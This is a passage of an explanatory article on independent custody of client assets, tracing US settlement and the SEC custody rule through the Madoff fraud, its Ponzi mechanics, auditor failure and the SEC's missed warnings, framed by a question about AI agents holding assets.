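# Independent custody of client assets after the Madoff fraud

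## What custody is and who checks it

Custody, in finance, means holding money or securities that belong to someone else, or having the power to take possession of them. Many investors leave their shares with a bank or brokerage firm, and their main evidence of ownership is a monthly or quarterly statement. Before the stock market crash of 1929, investors usually kept their own paper certificates, as Kappos, Bennett and Mariani (2020) recount in *Blockchain and Custody of Digital Assets*. The crash pushed them towards professional custodians, which created a new risk that the custodian would steal the assets.

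Looking after client assets (money and securities that belong to a client but that someone else manages or holds) involves four jobs: deciding what to buy and sell, holding the assets, recording what each client owns, and verifying that record against the assets themselves. In practice, verifying means asking whoever actually has the assets what they hold and comparing the answer with the record. A single firm can do the first three jobs honestly, and many do. But if it checks its records only against its own records, neither the firm nor its client learns anything.

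Bernard Madoff's New York firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC (BLMIS), chose its clients' investments, held their money and wrote their account statements. Nobody outside the firm had to confirm that the assets were there, and the securities on the statements did not exist. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, and Madoff pleaded guilty to eleven felonies in 2009. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists them in *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023).

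People now give money to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks for someone. The question is whether an agent that manages assets should also be able to hold them.

### The path of an ordinary share purchase

Suppose a client hires an adviser, a person or firm paid to give investment advice or manage portfolios. A bank holds the client's assets as custodian. The adviser decides to buy 100 shares of a listed company and sends the order to a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. The broker-dealer sends the order to an exchange, which matches it with a seller's order.

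The exchange's systems then send the trade's details to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), according to *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, a guide from NSCC's parent, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). NSCC becomes the counterparty to both the buying and selling firms and completes the trade if either one fails. It calculates the net amount that each firm owes or is due and sends those figures to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central US depository, which DTCC also owns. DTC moves the shares electronically from the selling firm's account, through NSCC's, to the buying firm's, while the firms' banks move the cash. Since May 2024, most US trades have had to settle by the next business day, according to *Understanding Settlement Cycles*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees broker-dealers.

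The shares are now with the broker-dealer, but the client's account is at the bank, so one step remains. The broker-dealer delivers the shares to the bank's account at DTC, and the bank releases the client's cash in exchange. DTCC explains in a guide to same-day settlement that a delivery like this between two members can go straight to DTC without netting at NSCC. Many clients don't need this step because their broker-dealer is also their custodian.

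By the end, five parties have each written something down.

| Party | Record it creates | What the record rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Its orders, and its own list of the client's holdings | Its own decisions and the broker-dealer's trade reports |
| Broker-dealer | The completed trade | The match on the exchange |
| Custodian | Each client's shares and cash | Deliveries into and out of its account at DTC |
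| DTC | Each member firm's total in each security | Deliveries that DTC itself processes |
| The company's transfer agent, which keeps its shareholder register | The registered owner, usually DTC's nominee, Cede & Co. | Transfers into and out of that name |

An adviser who wanted to fake this purchase could write anything in its own books, but it could not write in the custodian's, and neither the adviser nor the custodian can write in DTC's. The protection comes from separate firms keeping separate records as part of their ordinary work, so it doesn't require any of them to be suspicious of the others.

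DTC matters most here because nearly everything ends up in its custody. Virtually all share trades between US brokers pass through it, and DTCC (2025) announced in June 2025 that the securities in DTC's custody had passed $100 trillion. DTC is a New York trust company, and the state's financial regulator, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the SEC supervise or examine it (DTC, 2026).

But DTC's records show only what each member firm holds. In a diagram in DTCC's *Seamlessly Connecting Issuers to Shareholders*, one member is a broker-dealer with 40,000 shares of a company. The broker-dealer's own books divide those shares among four investors, who have 10,000, 5,000, 15,000 and 10,000. DTC's books show only the total of 40,000. According to DTCC's *What is an eligible security?*, DTC has no information on beneficial owners, the people for whom its members ultimately hold the shares.

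Suppose the broker-dealer had sent those four investors statements that added up to 60,000 shares. Each statement would look fine by itself. Someone would find the missing 20,000 only by adding up every client's holding and comparing the total with DTC's 40,000. They would also need the full list of clients, since a dishonest firm could leave a few off to make the totals agree.

DTC can confirm how much a firm holds, but it generally cannot confirm that a particular client's trade took place, partly because of netting. If one customer of a broker-dealer buys 100 shares and another customer sells 100 shares of the same company on the same day, the firm's net position does not change and DTC may have nothing to move, even though the purchase was real.

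### Deciding on trades without holding the assets

Most clients who hire an adviser to run a portfolio give the adviser discretionary authority, the power to decide trades without asking each time. This is a kind of control over the money, but US rules have long treated it as separate from custody.

The SEC (2003) added the first definition of custody to its rule for advisers. An adviser has custody if it holds client assets, directly or indirectly, or has any authority to obtain possession of them. This includes an adviser that signs cheques for a client or is the general partner of an investment partnership, since a general partner can usually dispose of whatever is in the partnership's account. Instructing a custodian to carry out or settle a trade does not count as custody.

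Under an arrangement called delivery versus payment, an adviser can trade repeatedly for a client without the client's money going anywhere the adviser can spend it. The client's custodian is generally under instructions to release cash only as securities of the agreed kind come in, and to release securities only as cash comes in. If the adviser orders 100 shares at $50 each, $5,000 leaves the account as the 100 shares arrive.

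This works well against plain theft. Delivery versus payment ensures that the account gets what the adviser ordered, but not that the purchase was sensible or the price fair. An adviser could buy junk from a friend at an inflated price, and every delivery would go through properly. The SEC said only that the arrangement "minimizes" the risk of misappropriation, and it was describing what custodians generally do, so some accounts may be set up differently.

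Many advisers deduct their fees directly from client accounts. In 2003, commenters asked the SEC to leave this power out of the definition of custody, but the SEC refused. An adviser who can withdraw a fee can withdraw too much, and counting the power as custody meant that clients would get the quarterly statements they needed to catch it. The SEC deliberately kept the definition wide because custody triggered protections that it wanted clients to have. What should count as custody is still being debated. Shaw (2026) reports in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* that an SEC proposal of October 2026 is meant to ensure that advisers can make discretionary trades without triggering the custody requirements.

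### Why a statement proves little by itself

When a client holds shares through a broker-dealer in the usual way, known in the trade as "street name", the broker-dealer's books are the only records in the chain that show the client's name. The company's register lists Cede & Co., and DTC's records list the broker-dealer. The SEC's investor bulletin *Holding Your Securities* explains this arrangement and presents it as a convenience. For most people it is, because there are no certificates to lose and selling is quick.

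Without an independent custodian, a client has nothing to check an account statement against. A statement is a printout of someone's records, so if the records are false, the statement will be false in the same way and will still look genuine. Receiving cash on request is only slightly better evidence, because a firm can pay one client with money that another has just deposited.

Clients can check their accounts much better if they get one statement from the adviser and another from a custodian that is a different firm. The SEC (2010) said that custodians report to clients so that clients can compare the two statements and see whether the transactions, including fee deductions, are proper. If the adviser and the custodian are the same firm, the comparison is of very little use.

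Even a separate custodian does not help if its statements never reach the client. Steven Wymer was an adviser whose fraud led to a criminal case in California in the early 1990s. In 1993 he told a Congressional subcommittee that he could misuse client assets only because the custodians sent their statements to him alone, according to the SEC's (2002) proposal to rewrite the custody rule. Wymer kept the real statements, which would have exposed him if his clients had seen them, and sent the clients invented ones.

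Where the issuer allows it, an investor can ask for direct registration, which puts the investor's own name on the company's register and brings statements from the company or its transfer agent. This makes trading more cumbersome, so it is a poor fit for anyone who wants an adviser to run a portfolio actively. If a broker-dealer fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) advances up to $500,000 per customer, including no more than $250,000 for cash, to cover missing property. SIPC coverage compensates customers after a loss but does not help them find out beforehand that their shares are missing.

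### The US rule before Madoff

In 1945 the SEC published a report on embezzlement by advisers and recommended that Congress let it regulate how they kept client assets. Congress gave it that power in 1960, and the SEC adopted the custody rule in 1962.

The 1962 rule was written when securities were paper and custody meant physical possession. An adviser with custody had to put clients' money in a bank account containing only clients' money. It had to label and separate clients' securities and keep them somewhere "reasonably safe", which did not have to be a bank or a brokerage. It also had to tell clients where their assets were held and send them a statement every quarter. Once a year, an independent accountant had to visit unannounced to check that the assets were there, which was called a surprise examination. Broker-dealers that met the SEC's capital requirements were exempt from all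 these requirements.

Forty years later the rule was out of date. Most securities had become electronic entries, though SEC staff still occasionally found an adviser keeping certificates in the office files. Advisers complained about the cost of the examination, which the SEC put at $8,000 a year in accountants' fees. The SEC had also come to think that the rule did little to deter theft. An adviser who meant to steal could fake the quarterly statements, and with only one examination a year, the theft might continue for many months before an accountant had a chance to see it. As evidence, the SEC cited half a dozen cases in which advisers had faked statements or otherwise deceived their clients. Those cases show that the rule could fail, but not how many thefts the examination had deterred, which nobody seems to have tried to estimate.

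The 2003 version required an adviser with custody to keep both money and securities with a qualified custodian, which meant a bank, a broker-dealer or one of a few other kinds of regulated institution. The adviser no longer needed a yearly surprise examination if it had reason to believe that the custodian sent statements directly to clients at least quarterly. Clients could now check their accounts more often than the accountant had, using statements that had not passed through the adviser, who was the most likely to alter them. But verification now depended on clients, who might not read the statements, rather than on an accountant hired to do the checking.

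Advisers could also keep to the old way, sending statements themselves and undergoing the yearly examination. The SEC left this option in mainly for privacy. Some advisers did not want a custodian, who might be a competitor, to learn who their clients were, and some had famous clients. It expected few takers: about 36 advisers would use the option for all their clients, and 675 more for roughly one client in a hundred. (The SEC abolished the option in 2009, after Madoff.)

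A larger gap was that the 2003 rule required a custodian of an approved type but not an independent one, meaning one that is neither the adviser nor under common control with it. An adviser that was also a broker-dealer or a bank could be its own qualified custodian, or use an affiliate. The SEC estimated that 156 advisers would do this, 123 of them broker-dealers and 33 of them banks. Such a firm could choose the trades, hold the assets and send the statements. Because the statements came from a qualified custodian, the rule did not require a surprise examination either.

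The SEC reasoned that these firms were already subject to other rules. Broker-dealers had to send their customers confirmations and statements. Since 1972 they had also been subject to the Customer Protection Rule, which, as Kappos and colleagues describe it, requires a broker-dealer to keep possession or control of the securities its customers have fully paid for. This is a strong duty, but a client with a statement had no way to tell whether a firm was obeying it. Checking that was up to the firm's auditor and the regulators who examined the firm.

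## How Madoff's control of trading, assets and records kept the fraud going

The 2003 rule allowed firms like BLMIS to be their own custodians. BLMIS had been a registered broker-dealer since 1960 and also registered as an adviser in 2006. Madoff owned all of it. The firm had three businesses. One was a market maker, which quotes prices at which it will buy and sell shares, and another traded for the firm's own profit. The fraud took place in the third, which managed clients' money. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York found in *Securities Investor Protection Corporation v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2010) that this business occupied a separate floor that only selected employees could enter.

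Much of what is known about the fraud comes from Madoff's guilty plea and from Irving Picard, the trustee a federal court appointed to recover clients' money. The bankruptcy court took most of its facts from these sources and from the guilty plea of Frank DiPascali, who helped Madoff run the client business day to day, so its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it might seem. The best evidence comes from Bruce Dubinsky, a forensic accountant. He works for Picard's side in the lawsuits, but he compared the client statements with market data and with outside records that BLMIS could not have altered.

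### Where client money went

A new client signed a standard agreement that gave Madoff full discretionary authority and left the client only the right to deposit cash and ask for it back. The cash went into an account at what is now JPMorgan Chase, known as the 703 account after the last digits of its number. At his plea hearing in *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), Madoff told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that he never invested the money as he had promised.

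Employees gave Madoff a daily report of the money that had come in and gone out. At the end of each day, BLMIS put its spare cash into Treasury bills and other short-term debt, where it stayed until a client wanted a withdrawal, the firm needed capital or Madoff wanted money for himself. The Customer Protection Rule requires a broker-dealer to keep a special bank account reserved for its customers. The bankruptcy court found that BLMIS kept $20,000 in that account from the end of 2002 until the firm collapsed.

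The 703 account took in about $150 billion between 1986 and 2008, according to a statement of facts that JPMorgan agreed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2014). Clients never had that much invested, because some of the money passed through the account more than once. In December 2001 alone, one wealthy client of the bank made $6.8 billion in transactions with Madoff, mostly in amounts of $90 million.

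JPMorgan's records accurately showed that BLMIS used no money from the 703 account to buy the stocks or options Madoff had promised, and sent none to other broker-dealers to buy them. But the banker in charge of the relationship thought that BLMIS used the account for rent and other routine expenses, and that it held perhaps tens of millions of dollars. From about 2005 the balance was at times well above $1 billion. The bank had half of the evidence needed to expose the fraud, but nobody there compared its records with what BLMIS was telling clients.

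### The strategy Madoff claimed to use

Madoff told most clients that he used a "split-strike conversion" strategy. He said he would buy a basket of 35 to 50 stocks from the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and protect it with options. When he saw no opportunity, he would sell everything and hold Treasury bills. The U.S. Department of Justice described these promises in its criminal charges in *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009).

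The options part is a real technique, usually called a collar. Suppose an investor buys shares for $100. The investor also buys a put option, which gives the right to sell them at $95, and sells a call option, which gives someone else the right to buy them at $105. If the shares fall to $80, the investor can still sell at $95 and loses $5 rather than $20. If they rise to $130, the investor has to sell at $105 and makes $5 rather than $30. The money from selling the call helps pay for the put. The "split" in the name refers to the two prices, which traders call strikes. Madoff claimed to use options on the whole index rather than on each stock, but the idea is the same.

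A collar smooths returns but doesn't make them high. The investor still gains and loses with the shares between the two strike prices, so most of Madoff's supposed profit had to come from buying just before prices rose and selling just after. His reported returns should also have moved somewhat with the index, but they barely did. From the end of 1996 to December 2008, the S&P 100's yearly returns ranged from a gain of 31% to a loss of 37%. BLMIS reported returns of 10% to 12% in most years and 20% in 1999, and never reported a loss, according to Picard's *Trustee's Statement of Material Facts in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

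The strategy was also impossible at the scale Madoff claimed. The bankruptcy court noted that the Chicago exchange did not have enough options to hedge the shares on his clients' statements.

Madoff's claim to trade shares in the largest companies was a good cover story because those shares trade in huge volumes, so a big order raises fewer questions. He also claimed to sell all the stocks before the end of each quarter. Large investment managers have to report their quarter-end shareholdings to the SEC on Form 13F. Because BLMIS supposedly held only Treasury bills and cash by then, Madoff avoided listing the stocks.

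### Trades invented from past prices

To produce a profitable trade, Madoff's staff collected past prices and trading volumes for the stocks in the basket, then chose the dates and prices that would give the return they wanted. According to the bankruptcy court, the target was 10% to 17% a year. Staff checked that the results fell within that range.

Operators then typed the chosen prices into an IBM AS/400 computer, which ran custom software from the early 1990s. The software copied the basket into every client's account in proportion to the account's size, then printed a confirmation for each trade and a monthly statement. Each month's invented profit was calculated on a balance that already included the previous month's. The computer was not connected to any market and could not place orders.

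Fewer than 245 accounts, about 5% of the active total, were outside the split-strike strategy, and staff made up their trades one account at a time. These accounts belonged to Madoff's relatives, employees and some favoured clients, and often showed far higher returns than the split-strike accounts. Picard alleged that the accounts of one investor, Jeffry Picower, showed returns of as much as 950% in a year.

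The method left errors that anyone with a list of old share prices could have found. One statement for December 2006 showed a sale of shares in the drug company Merck at $44.61, on a day when it never traded above $43.42. According to Picard, Dubinsky found almost 100,000 stock trades between 2000 and 2008 at prices outside the day's range. He also found 912 cases in which BLMIS's clients had supposedly traded more of a stock in a day than the whole market had. On 14 July 2000, their statements showed purchases of 2.8 million shares of the insurer AIG, when only 1.7 million had changed hands. Dubinsky (2024), in *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky*, points out that thousands of trades settled on weekends or holidays, when the exchanges were closed.

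Even so, most clients would have had trouble noticing these problems. Finding the AIG figure required adding up all the statements, and each client had only one. A client could have looked up the Merck price, but few people check their broker's prices against an old newspaper, and a single wrong price looks like a typing mistake.

BLMIS sent nearly all its statements by post. Only two of its thousands of clients received electronic statements, and those were data files. By 2000 most brokerage clients could see their accounts online, but a live account would have required BLMIS to show trades as they happened, and Madoff's staff needed to see how prices moved before making up the trades. Madoff told the district court that clients had no way of knowing from the statements that the trades had never taken place.

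### Paying withdrawals out of deposits

When clients asked for money, Madoff paid them from the 703 account, using cash that they or other clients had put in. This made the fraud a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Such a scheme can last a long time, even without new investors.

Suppose clients deposit $100 once with a manager who buys nothing. Each year the manager adds 10% to the balance on their statements, and the clients then withdraw 5% of the stated balance. At the end of the first year, the statements show $110, the clients withdraw $5.50, and the stated balance falls to $104.50. The manager has $94.50 in cash.

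The stated balance grows by 4.5% a year after withdrawals (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), and the withdrawals grow at the same rate. After *n* years, the stated balance is $100 × 1.045ⁿ, and the cash left is $100 − $5.50 × (1.045ⁿ − 1) / 0.045.

| End of year | Withdrawn that year | Balance on the statement | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $104.50 | $94.50 |
| 5 | $6.56 | $124.62 | $69.91 |
| 10 | $8.17 | $155.30 | $32.41 |
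| 13 | $9.33 | $177.22 | $5.62 |

The manager pays clients all the money they ask for, on time, for 13 years. In the 14th year, they ask for $9.75, but the manager has only $5.62.

New deposits postpone the end, but each one delays it by less than the one before. If another client puts in $100 at the end of year 13, the cash rises to about $106 and the stated balance to about $277. Withdrawals at the same rate then start at about $15 a year. The money runs out in the seventh year, so the second $100 keeps the scheme going for only six years, compared with 13 for the first.

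The scheme also depends on clients not withdrawing too much at once. At the end of year 10, the manager has enough cash to cover about a fifth of the stated balance. If clients then ask for a quarter of that balance, the manager cannot pay them all and the fraud ends.

The example leaves out the interest BLMIS earned on its cash and the money Madoff and people around him took out, but the firm ended in much the same way. The 703 account peaked at about $5.6 billion in August 2008, less than a tenth of what clients thought they had. Clients then began to withdraw money during the financial crisis. The balance was $3.7 billion on 16 October and about $3 billion on 29 October, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney And FBI Assistant Director-In-Charge Announce Filing Of Criminal Charges* (2014). It was about $234 million when federal agents arrested Madoff on 11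 December.

### What the trading business contributed

Madoff could point to two real trading businesses, which dealt with large institutions and answered to exchanges and clearing houses. He had also chaired the board of NASDAQ, a US stock market, for a time. The bankruptcy court found that the legitimate trading operations limited scrutiny of the client business.

Madoff told the district court that these businesses were "legitimate, profitable, and successful in all respects". The Justice Department charged that he had moved more than $250 million of clients' money into them between 2002 and 2008. The bankruptcy court called them unprofitable and found that client money had kept them going since at least 2007. Dubinsky traces such transfers back to the 1970s and concludes that from 2002 the trading side could not sustain profits without them. Madoff's account is hard to reconcile with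 the transfers, and he had a reason to present the businesses as clean because, according to him, his brother and two sons ran them.

Madoff wired some of the money to his London affiliate and back. He told people he bought clients' shares in European markets, and the transfers made it look as though he was paying for them. He also charged clients a commission of four cents a share on the purchases he never made, and some of these commissions also went to the trading businesses.

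### What the feeder funds contributed

Feeder funds took money from their own investors and passed it to BLMIS, bringing in far more cash than Madoff could easily have raised one client at a time. Fairfield Sentry, Kingate and Herald were among the larger ones. On 3 January 2007 the 703 account received $757 million, nearly all of it from feeder funds.

Feeder funds also put another firm between Madoff and the investors whose money he was taking. Those investors would expect the fund's managers to have checked where the money went. An analyst at JPMorgan, which had put its own money into some of the funds, reviewed them in October 2008 and doubted that the managers had done so. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the analyst described the managers' "apparent fear of Madoff" and thought that none of them dared to ask serious questions while the returns were good.

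BLMIS was fragile because it relied on a few very large clients, and a single fund could decide to withdraw hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the money that left the 703 account in the last months went to feeder funds. About $288 million of it ended up with JPMorgan, which had told British authorities in late October that Madoff's returns were probably too good to be true. JPMorgan did not tell American authorities until after his arrest, and in 2014 it paid a $1.7 billion penalty.

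### What the audit firm contributed

BLMIS had to file audited accounts with the SEC every year and sent parts of them to clients. From 1991 to 2008 the auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a firm with three employees, one of them semi-retired, in a strip mall north of New York City. David Friehling was its only practising accountant. BLMIS paid him between $12,000 and $14,500 a month in the mid-2000s, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Accountant for Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, LLC Charged with Fraud* (2009).

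Friehling certified BLMIS's accounts without properly auditing them. Prosecutors charged that he did not verify the firm's assets, examine the account that billions of dollars of client money passed through, or confirm that BLMIS had bought and held any securities. He was also not independent, because he or his wife had more than $500,000 in an account at BLMIS. Accountants who carry out audits must let other accountants review their work. The SEC (2009) alleged that Friehling avoided this review by telling his professional body for years that he did no audits. He pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge him with knowing about the Ponzi scheme, and he may not have known, since he had left his family's money in it.

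An honest audit would probably have ended the fraud. BLMIS's accounts left out tens of billions of dollars that it owed its clients, and according to the SEC, accurate accounts would have shown that it was insolvent. Friehling's signature let clients and regulators believe that someone outside the firm had already checked. Few of them seem to have asked how three people could audit a business of that size.

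### When the fraud began

Madoff told the district court that, as far as he could remember, the fraud began in the early 1990s, when a recession made it hard to give institutional clients the returns they expected. He later told the journalist Diana Henriques that he had entered a "gray area" after the 1987 crash by arranging artificial trades to help two clients avoid tax, and that the Ponzi scheme itself started in 1992. Financial Advisor recounts this in its obituary, *Bernard Madoff, Mastermind of Giant Ponzi Scheme, Dies at 82*.

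Prosecutors never accepted Madoff's date for the start of the fraud. At the plea hearing they said it began in the 1980s at the latest, and by 2014 they had moved the start to the 1970s. Dubinsky also found no evidence of real trading for clients as far back as the 1970s. In those years BLMIS claimed to use a different strategy, convertible arbitrage, which involves buying bonds or preferred shares that can be exchanged for ordinary shares, and selling the ordinary shares short to profit from small price differences. BLMIS sometimes reported that its clients had traded more of a security than the issuer had ever sold, and it reported trades in some securities after their issuers had called them in.

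BLMIS began claiming to use the split-strike strategy in the early 1990s, after an SEC investigation of another firm. The start date Madoff gave for the fraud is therefore roughly when he changed his account of how he made money, and the earlier trades seem to have been just as false. The evidence better supports a start in the 1970s, although the further back one goes, the more the case depends on the absence of records.

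### The stated balances and the money lost

The last statements BLMIS sent to clients, for November 2008, showed a total of $64.8 billion in about 4,800 accounts, but the firm had about $300 million in assets. The "$65 billion fraud" in many headlines comes from the statement total, which is $73.1 billion if accounts with negative balances are excluded.

The second figure is the principal lost, the cash that clients put in and never got back. Picard (2026), in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, puts it at about $20 billion. The other $45 billion or so was fictitious profit that Madoff's staff had typed into a computer.

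In the example of the $100 deposit, the clients' statement shows $177 in year 13, but they have already withdrawn $94 of their own money, so they can still lose at most about $6 of principal. At BLMIS, clients who joined early had often withdrawn more than they deposited, and the excess came from people who joined later.

After the collapse, the courts had to decide how much clients could claim. Many clients claimed the balances on their last statements, arguing that the law protects what customers legitimately expect to find in their accounts. The bankruptcy court sided with Picard, who counted deposits minus withdrawals because those were the only real transactions. A higher court upheld the decision in 2011. If the clients had won, people who had already profited from the fraud would have shared the recovered money with people who had lost their savings, in proportion to balances that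 Madoff had made up.

By August 2026 Picard had recovered or reached agreements to recover $15.485 billion, according to the Madoff Trustee (2026). Fortune (2018) reported that much of it came from lawsuits against clients who had withdrawn more than they deposited. A separate Justice Department fund also paid people who had lost money through feeder funds. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that its recipients were due to get back an average of about 94% of their proven losses. These recoveries are unusually high for a Ponzi scheme, but they took more than 15 years.

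### Which checks the fraud could pass

A careful client of BLMIS could have compared each trade confirmation with the monthly statement, and the two would have matched because one computer printed both. The client could also have requested money and received it promptly, asked for the audited accounts, or looked up the firm's SEC registration. BLMIS passed these checks for decades, but they all relied on its own records, its auditor's word or its having some cash left.

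Studying the returns was a better check, but it could only make people suspicious. In 1993 a senior investment officer and an analyst at one of JPMorgan's predecessors met Madoff and could not work out how he made such steady profits in a volatile market. They concluded that he might be smoothing the results with money from his market-making business. That explanation was wrong but plausible, and people who want to keep a good investment can usually find one like it.

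BLMIS could not have passed an independent count of its clients' assets. The firm had a single account at DTC. According to Picard, when Dubinsky compared DTC's records with BLMIS's, the trading business's shares matched, but he found none of the shares listed on client statements. On 31 October 2005, the clearing house for US options showed BLMIS with 20 contracts of one S&P 100 call option, which belonged to the trading business. Client statements for that day listed 658,342 contracts.

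Madoff's staff installed software that printed imitation DTC reports, evidently because they knew DTC's real records could expose the fraud. Dubinsky found dozens of fake DTC screens in the firm's files. Anyone who asked BLMIS for proof of its holdings could therefore have received a convincing fake, and would have had to get the figures directly from DTC to learn the truth.

A count of the securities would also have had to be complete to expose the fraud, because BLMIS held some real ones. Its trading business owned shares, and it bought Treasury bills with clients' cash, though these did not match the ones on their statements. A visitor who asked only to see some securities would have seen some, but would have needed to know the total BLMIS owed all its clients to see how little that was. BLMIS hid that total too, reporting only 23 clients when it registered as an adviser.

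## The warnings the SEC received and the check it never made

The SEC could have asked DTC at any time what BLMIS held, and it repeatedly received warnings that gave it reason to ask. Five days after Madoff's arrest, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, asked David Kotz to find out why the agency had not believed those warnings. Kotz was the SEC's inspector general, whose job was to investigate the agency's failures. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people, and on 31 August 2009 he issued a report of more than 450 pages, known as OIG-509.

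Kotz (2009) summarized the findings for a Senate committee ten days later in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's client business. Its examiners, who review firms' books, looked at that business three times, and its enforcement staff, who investigate suspected violations, did so twice. None of them confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

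### Six complaints and two articles

| Date | Source | What the SEC learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A complaint about an unregistered investment company | The company promised "100%" safe investments with high, steady returns, and it placed all the money with Madoff |
| May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment manager | Madoff's returns and options trades looked impossible |
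| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody else could reproduce the returns, which had not moved with the stock market in over ten years |
| April 2004 | Internal emails that SEC examiners found at another firm | The firm had invested with Madoff, and its staff thought he was misrepresenting his options trades |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | The investor suspected a massive scheme and had withdrawn more than $5 million |
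| December 2006, with more detail in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a dead client's billions with his firm's money, and he kept two sets of records |

The SEC also knew of two articles from May 2001, one in the trade newsletter MARHedge and one in the financial weekly *Barron's*. Both questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady.

Some of these warnings shared a source, since journalists at MARHedge had been working from Markopolos's material. But the firm behind the 2004 emails had done its own analysis from public information while checking on its investment. One email contained a step-by-step explanation of why Madoff's claimed options trades could not be real. The examiners who found the emails thought they showed "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all."

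The SEC dealt with the last complaint partly by asking Madoff about it, though he had reason to lie if the complaint was true. In January 2007 an enforcement attorney asked Madoff's lawyer whether Madoff had ever managed money for Norman Levy, the dead client. The lawyer called the next day and said Madoff had not, according to the attorney's phone log, the SEC's *Miscellaneous Calls Starting 1/12/06* (2006).

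### Markopolos and the size of the options market

Markopolos worked at Rampart, an investment firm that had sold a similar options strategy for years. Its marketing staff wanted a product with returns like Madoff's, and he became convinced that nobody could build one. In his March 2001 submission, included in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), he gave three possible explanations for Madoff's returns: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme.

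His best argument used only public figures and simple division. A document from a fund that invested with Madoff stated that the calls Madoff sold and the puts he bought each matched the value of his shares. These were options on the S&P 100 index. The Chicago exchange published the open interest, which is the number of contracts that traders had opened and not yet closed, and Madoff could not have held more exchange-traded options than that.

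Each contract covers $100 times the level of the index. On 2 May 2000 the index closed at 776.75, so one contract covered $77,675 of shares. The exchange had 102,745 calls outstanding, enough to cover about $8.0 billion, and 122,731 puts, enough for about $9.5 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff was managing from $3 billion to more than $7 billion, while the journalists at MARHedge thought it was over $12 billion. Madoff would have needed one call and one put for every $77,675 he managed.

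| Money in the strategy | Contracts of each kind needed | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have accounted for about a third of the market, and the professionals who traded these options would have known about him. The shortage was worse than the table suggests, because the open interest included options at every strike price and expiry date, and only some of them suited the strategy. BLMIS's statements for October 2005 listed 658,342 call contracts, more than six times the number of calls of all kinds that Markopolos had counted in 2000.

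An executive at the Chicago exchange told Markopolos in September 2006 that several S&P 100 options traders also thought Madoff was a fraudster, according to a timeline by Markopolos that Reg Compliance Watch published. Markopolos later told Congress that the SEC could have gone to Chicago and talked to the traders, according to the Risk.net article *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*.

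Madoff could have answered that he traded the options privately with banks, in deals that would not appear in the exchange's figures. The firm behind the 2004 emails had considered this and found it inconceivable that anyone would take the other side of the trades. Jayanth Varma, a finance professor who reviewed Markopolos's 2005 submission, notes that Markopolos addressed this point too. Private trades on that scale would have exceeded banks' limits on dealings with one customer. Markopolos asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the banks' trading and operations staff.

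Markopolos also challenged Madoff's returns. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. In August 1998 the index fell 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. From 1993 to 1999 a publicly traded fund with a similar strategy earned 10.27% a year, while Madoff reported 15.62%. These results were suspicious, but a manager could have avoided the losses by selling everything before each fall, and one investor told Markopolos that Madoff had done so in July 1998. The options argument was harder to answer, because good timing would not have increased the number of options available.

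The 2001 submission also came close to identifying the custody problem. One investor had tried to verify Madoff's performance by having the brokerage statements sent directly to its own custodian, but the statements came from Madoff's brokerage arm. Markopolos wrote beside this example that there was no independent oversight.

Markopolos told the SEC that he had suspicions but no hard evidence. He offered to write questions for its auditors, and even to join them in disguise. By October 2005 he was much surer. His submission that month, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Markopolos (2009), in *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, says that he submitted his case to the SEC's Boston office three times and that Boston sent it on to New York each time.

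### The outside checks that the SEC began

Kotz hired consultants from the firm FTI, who told him that the most critical step in examining a possible Ponzi scheme is to verify the trading through an independent third party. SEC staff started to do this several times over 14 years.

In 1992, the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme, then learned that Madoff had made all the investment decisions. When it examined Madoff's firm, it sought the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC) but got them from Madoff, who could have faked them. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, later concluded that there was "an excellent chance" that records from DTC itself would have exposed the fraud that year.

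The associate's customers all got their money back, and the SEC took no steps to investigate Madoff. According to Kotz, the SEC's staff seem not to have considered that Madoff might have taken the money from other clients.

In 2004, SEC examiners in Washington who were following up on the hedge fund manager's complaint drafted a letter asking for trade data from NASD, the industry regulator that later became FINRA. They never sent it, explaining that reviewing the data would have taken too long. Kotz's expert thought the data would have revealed the Ponzi scheme, since NASD would have had no record of most of the trades on clients' statements.

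In 2005, a separate team in New York was following up the emails from 2004. Lamore (2005), in *BLM Update*, told his fellow examiners that he had found large transactions involving Barclays in BLMIS's operating account. After consulting his staff, Madoff told Lamore that Barclays cleared trades for brokers in London.

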